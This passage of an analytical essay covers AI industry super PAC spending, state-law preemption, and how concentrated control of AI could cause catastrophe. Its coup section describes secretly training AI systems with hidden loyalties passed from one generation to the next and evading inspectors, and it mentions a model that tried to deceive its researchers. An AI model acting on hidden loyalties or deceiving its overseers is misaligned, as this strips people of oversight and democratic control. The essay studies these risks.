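Leading the Future copied its approach from Fairshake, which Andreessen Horowitz had also funded. According to The Argument, an online magazine, Fairshake spent $40 million against Brown, $10 million against the Senate candidate Katie Porter and $2 million against Representative Jamaal Bowman in the previous election cycle, and all three lost. In the magazine's view, this probably made many other politicians hesitate to propose rules that the cryptocurrency industry disliked.

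A super PAC can spend much less by threatening members of Congress than by campaigning against them. Suppose a House member thinks that sponsoring a strict AI bill brings a 10% chance of an $8 million attack, which would cut the member's chance of re-election from 90% to 70%. Sponsoring the bill then lowers that chance by 0.10 × 20 = 2 percentage points. A member who cares deeply about AI will accept that, but one who is only mildly interested may drop the bill without the super PAC spending anything. In principle, a single $8 million attack could frighten all 535 members of Congress, at about $15,000 each.

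The cryptocurrency industry's experience provides some support for this theory. In June 2025, seven months after Brown's defeat, 18 Democratic senators voted for a law on digital currencies that the industry wanted. But President Trump and many Republicans also wanted it, and some of the Democrats may have thought it was good policy. The threat looks weaker now that Brown has won despite the $64 million spent against him, and White argues that lawmakers have much less reason to fear the industry.

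There is even less evidence that threats work for AI. Members of Congress have introduced dozens of AI bills, so they are not afraid of the subject, although nobody can count the bills that members were too frightened to write. The political scientist Pepper Culpepper argued in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) that business usually gets its way on matters the public ignores and often loses once voters pay attention. Few voters care about the reserves behind a digital currency, but many care about issues that AI raises, such as jobs and electricity bills. Fortune (2026) reported that advertisements by AI and cryptocurrency groups in the March Illinois primaries concentrated on opposing Trump and only occasionally alluded to their industries. This suggests that the groups doubted the appeal of their own cause.

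Altman was blunter, saying in early October that AI money in politics was clearly not working (Charles, 2026, *OpenAI CEO Admits AI Election Spending Flopped Massively*). By then he had reason to distance OpenAI from Brockman's gift, and Campaign Legal Center counts Altman himself among the industry's donors. But if he had thought the spending was quietly succeeding, he would have had no need to call it a failure.

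### Overriding state laws

Leading the Future's main goal is preemption, a national law or order that overrides state laws on the same subject. The companies were asking for it before the network existed. In March 2025 OpenAI urged the White House to shield AI developers from state rules, and in May the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Large technology companies and Andreessen Horowitz supported the idea. Amodei opposed the ten-year ban in a newspaper essay, calling it too blunt.

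On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill. That margin exaggerates the opposition. Two senators had been negotiating a five-year version with exceptions, but their deal had just collapsed, and once the ban was sure to fail, even its main supporter, Ted Cruz, voted to remove it. Still, the companies didn't get the ban they wanted, despite a sympathetic president and Congress. Republican governors and child-safety campaigners had helped defeat it. Leading the Future launched the following month, so the vote isn't evidence that super PACs are ineffective, though it may help explain why donors turned to one.

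Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that Republican leaders were again looking for a way to pass preemption that November. They considered adding it to the annual defence bill but left it out. In December Trump signed an order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening some states' broadband funding. A president can't repeal a state law by order, so the companies gained an ally in court but less certainty than they had asked for. The order came before the networks had spent most of their money, so executives' access to the president and his existing views explain it better than election spending does.

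In June 2026 two members of the House, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, proposed a draft that would override state AI laws for three years. Kelley's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026) reports that it would also write existing federal AI programmes into law. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. On 23 July Obernolte and others introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would set uniform national standards for the largest developers. Its requirements include independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

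The terms of preemption have therefore become less favorable to companies. In 2025 they could hope for ten years without state rules and offer almost nothing in return. By the summer of 2026, the leading proposals would have given them three years, or national rules that included audits. Some companies may be content with that, since one set of moderate rules can be cheaper to follow than several different ones.

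Congress was still working through dozens of AI bills in mid-September (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). Leading the Future was still campaigning for a national rulebook in November. Any bill this Congress hasn't passed lapses when the next Congress begins on 3 January 2027. Preemption could return under the Democrats, because Trahan and others in the party have supported versions of it, but they will probably ask for more in exchange.

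### What companies got in California, New York and Europe

| Measure | What companies wanted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 (2024) | OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic asked for changes, got some, and then cautiously favoured it | The governor vetoed it |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | Anthropic endorsed it. OpenAI and Meta preferred national rules | The governor signed it |
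| New York's RAISE Act (2025) | Industry groups wanted a veto or a much narrower law | The governor signed a narrower version |
| The EU's rules for high-risk AI | European companies and trade associations wanted a two-year pause | A delay of about 16 months for most uses |

SB 1047 would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to test them for catastrophic risks and be able to shut them down. The state could have sued developers whose carelessness caused great harm. Governor Gavin Newsom objected that the bill covered models based on their size and cost rather than how people used them. Musk supported the bill, while several prominent California Democrats in Congress opposed it, so the dispute was not simply between companies and politicians.

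A year to the day after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, protects employees who raise concerns, and allows fines of up to $1 million. It leaves out the vetoed bill's requirement that developers be able to shut a model down and its special liability for catastrophes. New York also weakened its bill, the RAISE Act. The legislature's version prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million for repeated violations. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed the prohibition and cut the highest fine to $3 million.

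Companies that wanted no state regulation lost in both states, but they did much better on the details. The final laws dropped the provisions that could have stopped a release or made it ruinously expensive, so companies still decide whether to release a model. Lobbying is a more likely cause of these changes than election money, because Leading the Future had barely begun to spend when Hochul signed. The governors also had their own reasons. After his veto, Newsom had asked a group of experts for advice, and they recommended transparency. Hochul wanted New York's law to resemble California's. Both would have worried about driving away investment even without lobbying.

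In Europe, companies got a delay to AI rules without spending anything on elections. The AI Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, were due to apply from August 2026. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the French AI developer Mistral, called for a two-year pause. CCIA, the trade association that later supported Anthropic in court, also wanted a pause. A European Commission spokesman first ruled one out, but in November the Commission proposed a delay. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and national governments agreed to move most of the high-risk rules to December 2027.

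Companies got roughly two-thirds of the delay they had asked for, but lobbying was only one of several reasons. The technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were late, the Trump administration was pressing Europe to loosen its digital rules, and many European governments feared that their own industry was falling behind. Companies had also asked to pause the rules for general-purpose models, which matter most to frontier AI companies, but those rules took effect on schedule.

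### Why so little money?

In a 2003 paper, *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?*, the political scientists Stephen Ansolabehere and James Snyder and the economist John de Figueiredo asked why companies don't spend far more if politicians are for sale. In 2000 the US government spent about $134 billion on defence procurement, while defence companies and people connected to them gave about $11 million to campaigns. They also reviewed about 40 studies of how contributions affected votes in Congress. In three cases out of four, the contributions had no clear effect or appeared to reduce support for what the donors wanted.

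They concluded that most donors give because they care about politics and enjoy taking part, much as people join a cause. That explanation fits some AI donors. For someone worth $10 billion, a $25 million gift is the same share of wealth as $250 for someone with $100,000. Brockman said he gave in a personal capacity, and he stopped when giving became unpleasant.

But a small effect can still justify the expense. If preemption were worth $10 billion to the industry, a $100 million campaign would pay for itself by raising the chance of a law by one percentage point. Nobody could detect an effect that small in election results. If AI companies believed that $100 million would raise the chance by ten percentage points, they would have good reason to spend several times as much. The 2003 paper also predates the 2010 court decisions that created super PACs, through which a few very rich people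 can now give on a scale that its data did not include.

For a broader study of lobbying, *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Frank Baumgartner and four colleagues followed 98 randomly chosen issues in Washington for four years. Policy didn't change on about 60% of them. Overall, the side with more money was only slightly more likely to win. Money may still matter, because existing policy already reflects earlier contests that well-funded groups often won, and defending a policy is much easier than changing one.

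That advantage helps AI companies when they oppose a strict federal law, since they only need Congress to do nothing, but it hurts them when they want Congress to preempt state laws. While the deadlock continues, they face no federal limits on their models but a growing number of state laws. A company that fears state laws more than federal ones should therefore be willing to accept some federal regulation to break the deadlock, and the FRONTIER Act offers roughly that trade.

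The best-known evidence that wealth determines policy is *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), in which Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared 1,779 proposed policy changes with what people at different incomes wanted. The government adopted about 45% of the changes that 80% of affluent Americans favoured, and about 18% of those that only 20% favoured. Once Gilens and Page allowed for the views of the affluent and of interest groups, the average citizen's preferences made almost no difference.

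Critics answer that the rich and the middle class usually want the same things, which makes it hard to tell whom the government is following. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien found in 2017 that majorities of the two groups disagreed on only 185 of the 1,779 proposals. The rich got their way on 53% of those and the middle class on 47%. With 185 cases, chance would often produce a gap of that size. Omar Bashir objected in 2015 that the original statistical model explains very little of which policies pass and can fail to detect average citizens' influence when it exists.

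"Affluent" in these studies means roughly the top tenth of incomes, so they can't measure the influence of three households with $75 million. Preemption is an unusually good test of that influence because the donors want to override state AI laws, while most voters in Tech Oversight's December 2025 poll wanted states to be able to pass them. If Congress overrides those laws and puts little in their place, Gilens and Page's account will look stronger. After two defeats in 2025 and more than a year of campaigning, the donors still don't have such a law.

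## Does control by a few people raise the risk of catastrophe?

A small group that controls advanced AI could cause a catastrophe in two ways. Its members might release a dangerous system that they believe is safe, or they might take or keep power by using a system that works as intended. A precaution against one danger can make the other worse. For example, keeping a model inside the company protects the public from a bad release, but it also gives a few insiders a tool that nobody else has.

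*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) calls a risk catastrophic if it affects roughly a tenth of the world's population but leaves recovery possible, and existential if humanity could never recover. It classes a totalitarian regime that nobody can remove as existential, so a seizure of power could count as existential even if it killed few people.

### Honest mistakes

When several people can each act alone, the most optimistic of them decides for everybody, and that person is often the one who has made the biggest mistake. This can happen even if all of them care only about the common good. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) illustrates the problem with Thomas Austin, a wealthy Australian landowner who imported a dozen or two European rabbits for hunting in 1859, thinking that a few could do little harm.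 Many other people could have introduced rabbits and had not done so. Austin's rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

If each of *N* people has a chance *p* of wrongly judging a dangerous system safe, and their errors are independent, then

chance that somebody releases it = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ

The table assumes that each person has a 10% chance of mistaking a dangerous system for a safe one, and the same chance of the opposite mistake.

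| Who decides | Chance of releasing a dangerous system | Chance of blocking a safe one |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 10% | 10% |
| Five people, any of whom can release it | 41% | 0.001% |
| Five people, by majority vote | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Five people, all of whom must agree | 0.001% | 41% |

Going from one decider to five makes a bad release four times as likely if each can act alone, but only about a twelfth as likely if a majority must agree. The number of deciders matters less than whether they can act alone. No frontier AI company needs its rivals' permission to release a model, so the industry is closest to the case in which each can act alone. Giving every decider a veto almost eliminates bad releases but blocks many good ones. Bostrom and colleagues regard this as the unilateralist's curse in reverse, citing the vetoes of the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council.

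Real errors are rarely independent, because AI companies share much of the same research and staff. Suppose that half the time all five people reach the same judgement, right or wrong, because they rely on the same evidence. The chance of a bad release then falls from 41% to 25% if each can act alone, but rises from 0.9% to 5.4% if they vote. If they always reach the same judgement, the chance is 10% either way, the same as with one person deciding. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) warns that failures can also become correlated when important institutions depend on the same AI models. If five boards asked one model whether a release was safe, a single error by the model could mislead them all.

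The people who can release a frontier model are also self-selected, since someone who thought such models too dangerous would probably not have started a company to build them. Bostrom and colleagues note that a vote among those able to act therefore leaves out people who gave up that ability because they judged the project harmful. If this selection raised each person's chance of error to 30%, a majority of five would be wrong 16% of the time, more often than one person with a 10% chance of error. Including outsiders in the vote could help, and there is also a moral case for it because they would share the consequences.

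When people can't vote on a decision, they can still allow for the unilateralist's curse by being more cautious. An executive who knows that four rivals examined a similar model and held it back should suspect that they noticed something the executive missed.

The best objection to a rule against acting alone is that it might have blocked a lot of progress in the past, as Bostrom and colleagues admit. They give the example of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War although most people with access to them presumably thought this was wrong. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* emphasizes this admission. But a rule for releasing AI models need not cover whistleblowers. It makes most sense for irreversible actions that could do enormous damage, such as letting anyone download a model that is good at designing weapons.

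### Deliberate risks in a race

Competition can also lead people to take risks they know about. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI then causes a disaster with a probability of one minus its level of safety. Enmity, *e*, is how much a team minds a rival's success, from 0 if it doesn't care who wins to 1 if losing is as bad as a disaster. If there are *n* teams and none knows its own or anyone else's capability,

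risk of disaster = 1 − *µ* ÷ (*en*), or zero if *µ* is at least *en*

With *µ* at 1, the model gives these risks:

| | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Enmity of 1, no team knows any capabilities | 50% | 80% |
| Enmity of 0.5, no team knows any capabilities | 0% | 60% |
| Enmity of 1, every team knows every capability | 67% | 83% |

Adding teams to an AI race makes it more dangerous because each team has less to lose by being careless. A small cut in safety raises a team's chance of winning by the same amount no matter how many rivals it has. But a team's carelessness matters to it only if it wins, which happens half the time in a race of two and a fifth of the time in a race of five.

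Armstrong and colleagues conclude that merging teams or building trust between them would usually reduce the risk. They also find that teams take more risks when they know each other's capabilities, since a team that sees a close rival has a reason to hurry. Publishing detailed measurements of who is ahead could therefore encourage risk-taking. This finding isn't an argument against sharing safety information, which their model leaves out.

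Fewer teams are usually safer, but the reverse is true when skill matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one. With *µ* at 6 and enmity at 0.5, the risk of catastrophe is 2.1% for two teams and 0.5% for five.

These percentages follow from the model's assumptions, so they don't measure how likely a real disaster is. The model also assumes that teams know how risky their own systems are, and that a team without rivals would take every precaution. A real monopoly might be careless because it is overconfident or wants to save money. The model also doesn't cover what the winner does with a powerful AI that works. Executives who fear that a rival would use it to dominate everyone else have an enmity close to 1, so this fear can make the race more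 dangerous.

### Using AI to take power

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize control of a country, including an established democracy. The paper considers AI that surpasses the best human experts at weapons design, strategy and hacking. The people who might attempt such a coup include heads of state and military officials as well as the leaders of AI companies, so transferring control of AI to the government would not remove the danger. The paper makes no claim about how many such people would want to try.

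Davidson and colleagues begin their argument with the fact that rulers need other people. Even a dictator depends on soldiers to follow orders, officials to carry out policies and workers to keep the economy running, and all of them can refuse. If AI systems and robots did those jobs, people would lose this check on rulers. The paper estimates that by 2030 the largest AI company could run between a million and ten billion AI workers, assuming that AI used computing power as efficiently as a human brain.

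Replacing soldiers will probably take much longer than replacing programmers, since it requires reliable robots as well as capable software. Davidson and colleagues accept that automation will be gradual and that armies will be cautious, but they think a war could speed up the process. Coup plotters might not need to replace every soldier, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces did not intervene. Still, a partly automated army would depend on people for fuel, repairs and electricity, and those people could stop working.

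The argument also requires that someone can direct an AI system's loyalty, because an army of robots that obeyed the constitution would be no use to someone plotting to seize power. This could happen openly. A government in a hurry might train military robots to follow both the law and the president, without specifying which comes first when they conflict. It could also happen secretly. A chief executive whose AI systems did most of the company's research could tell them to make the next generation loyal to him or her. Each generation would then pass this loyalty on to its successor, until the armed forces bought one of these systems.

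There are good reasons to doubt that using AI to stage a coup would be easy. The public and legislators would press for military AI that obeys the law, and testers might discover a hidden loyalty from a system's behaviour or its training data. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge both points, but worry that inspectors would have weaker AI than the company they were inspecting. When they wrote, secretly building in such a loyalty would have taken so much technical work that the plotter's coworkers would probably have noticed. Developers also have trouble making AI obey them at all, as OpenAI found when GPT-6.1 Astra tried to deceive its researchers. The AI could therefore betray the plotter, which ought to deter a sensible one. But this wouldn't protect anyone else, because the AI might carry out the coup first and then keep power for itself.

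The remaining premise is that a few people will have the most powerful AI before everyone else does. Companies already use new models internally before releasing them. Anthropic, for example, developed Claude 3.5 Sonnet between January and March 2024 and released it in June. Such a delay would matter much more if AI sped up its own development. Davidson estimates a 40% chance that AI will make three years of progress in the first four months after it fully automates AI research. At that speed, a company one month ahead of its rivals would be ahead by nine months of ordinary progress.

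The number of developers could also grow, which would weaken this premise. Davidson and colleagues cite a data set in which only four groups had trained the most expensive models up to 2020 and more than 20 have done so since, but they expect rising costs or government centralisation to reduce the number. Early in 2026, four American companies were less than a month apart, but that comparison covered only released models.

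Unreleased models may be further apart than released ones, and only the companies' own people can use them. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) describes an Axios report that employees at Anthropic and OpenAI were asking whether some internal models could safely be released. If a company keeps such a model to itself, outsiders are safer from misuse by the public but have less protection against misuse by the company.

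Early access already exists to some extent, but armies that need no human soldiers don't, so a sudden robot coup looks distant. AI could still help someone take power even if some of the premises aren't completely true. Davidson and colleagues suggest that a leader with exclusive access to very capable AI could use it for propaganda, political strategy and finding weaknesses in a constitution. These are familiar ways of undermining a democracy and don't require robots.

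### Fewer developers or more?

An agreement on safety would be easier with fewer developers. If each company is 87% likely to keep a promise to slow down, the chance that all of them keep it is about 50% with five companies and 76% with two. Governments would also have fewer companies to inspect and fewer copies of dangerous models to protect from thieves.

A single developer would be especially dangerous if its leaders wanted power. Davidson and colleagues point out that there might be no outsider with the expertise to check its systems for hidden loyalties, and that the government and the army would both depend on one supplier. They want companies to share advanced capabilities with several independent groups, and armies to buy AI from several suppliers. They also oppose merging AI development into one central project unless that is necessary to reduce other risks.

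Distributing control widely carries its own risk, known as the unilateralist's curse. If 100 people can each release a dangerous system, and each has only a 1% chance of wrongly thinking it safe, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them will release it. Letting more people act alone protects against a dominant ruler but makes mistakes and misuse more likely.

These aims conflict less if different people hold different powers. Outsiders could inspect models, use them under supervision and vote on their release without being able to copy or release them on their own. Checks inside a company already divide power to some extent, though a board that the chief executive can replace adds little. The inspectors would need enough expertise and computing power to disagree with the company, and enough independence not to share all its mistakes. They would also need some protection from governments,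 which could otherwise use the inspection system to take control of the models.

### What 272 experts thought

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts from 37 countries to rate 24 risks. They used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own answers. The survey ran in three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three. For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was by late 2030.

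| | Power centralisation | Competitive dynamics | Dangerous capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average severity, out of 5 | 3.47 | 3.49 | 3.49 |
| Chance of catastrophe if current practices continue | 18.0% | 16.6% | 21.5% |
| Chance of catastrophe with practical safeguards | 11% | 7% | 12% |

The experts rated power centralisation fourth for severity, though the top four risks had nearly equal ratings. The 18% is an average, with a confidence interval from 12.1% to 24.8%. Asked to choose their three greatest concerns from all 24 risks, 23.5% of the experts included power centralisation, second only to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%.

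The 18% figure covers more than the chance of an AI coup. The survey defined power centralisation as AI concentrating power and resources in certain groups, leading to an unfair distribution of benefits and more inequality. A catastrophe could mean over a million deaths, the collapse of democracy around the world, or a financial loss of over $100 billion. Some experts may have been thinking of a dictatorship and others of a very unequal economy.

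The experts were also specialists in AI risk rather than proven forecasters, and some had volunteered through a public form. People who worry about AI are more likely to enter the field and to answer such a survey. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give higher probabilities to extreme events than the best forecasters do. The comparisons between risks are probably more useful than the percentages, because an expert who exaggerates one risk may exaggerate the others.

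The experts estimated that practical safeguards would cut the chance of catastrophe from concentrated power by about two-fifths, and from competition between developers by more than half. They considered the two risks almost equally severe, so trying to reduce the first simply by creating more competitors could worsen the other.

### Handing decisions to AI

A few people could also shape the future by giving up control to machines. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, published by Axios on 25 November 2026, Mills (2026) reported that many people inside Anthropic thought humanity should hand some decisions to superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than any person. According to unnamed sources, some employees agreed that humanity would do so, and in many cases should. They reasoned that once AI was demonstrably better at curing diseases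 or preventing disasters, refusing could be unethical.

Mills also quoted Amodei's remarks. In a February interview, Amodei said of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. In a 2024 essay, he described a possible economy in which AI systems would distribute resources according to what they thought worth rewarding in people. But he also said that people should stay in charge in many cases, even if they made worse decisions. Rival leaders have publicly taken a firmer position. Alexandr Wang of Meta wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI."

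Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea" but distinguished it from letting AI complete a task such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He thought AI should remain subject to democratic processes. He also accused rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning", meaning that they repeat slogans about human control without changing their products (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). Mustafa Suleyman, the head of AI at Microsoft, agreed with him about the slogans.

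Axios told Castro that it stood by the report. The original headline, about "surrendering human free will", went further than the article, whose sources described handing over only some decisions. The article gave no figure for how many employees held the view. Amodei rejected the most extreme version clearly enough, but The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that he did not address his earlier remarks. His comment about life-critical cases fits his distinction if he meant driving or surgery. The distinction is harder to reconcile with an economy in which AI decides what to reward, although he raised that only as a possibility.

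Altman has also called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", so the two rivals' stated positions are close. The greater disagreement may be about whether anyone can prevent it. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, describes a "silent consensus" in the industry that AI will replace people as the driving force in society. In The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he says people hold this view because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they think it is good. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes an unnamed person who builds AI at a large laboratory and expects AI to rule humanity, hopefully benevolently, though he would prefer another outcome. One conversation can't show how common that view is. If the people building AI believe this outcome is inevitable, they have less reason to look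 for alternatives.

In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that most AI leaders know that handing control to AI is unpopular but have no better plan, and that the only stable alternative he knows of is not to build superintelligence. That may be too pessimistic, since people can delegate a lot without giving up control permanently. Sienicki and Sienicki treat delegation as permanent disempowerment only if people no longer have a realistic way to reverse it. For example, a city could let AI run its traffic lights and return to the old system if the AI performed badly.

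Taking back the job of designing AI would be much harder, because after several generations people might no longer understand the systems well enough to replace them. Whoever trained the early generations could also have influenced the values of all the later ones, without any vote. Amodei said that limits might be needed on using AI too autonomously to build its successors. Such limits would restrict his own company, whose business plan relies on AI improving its successors.
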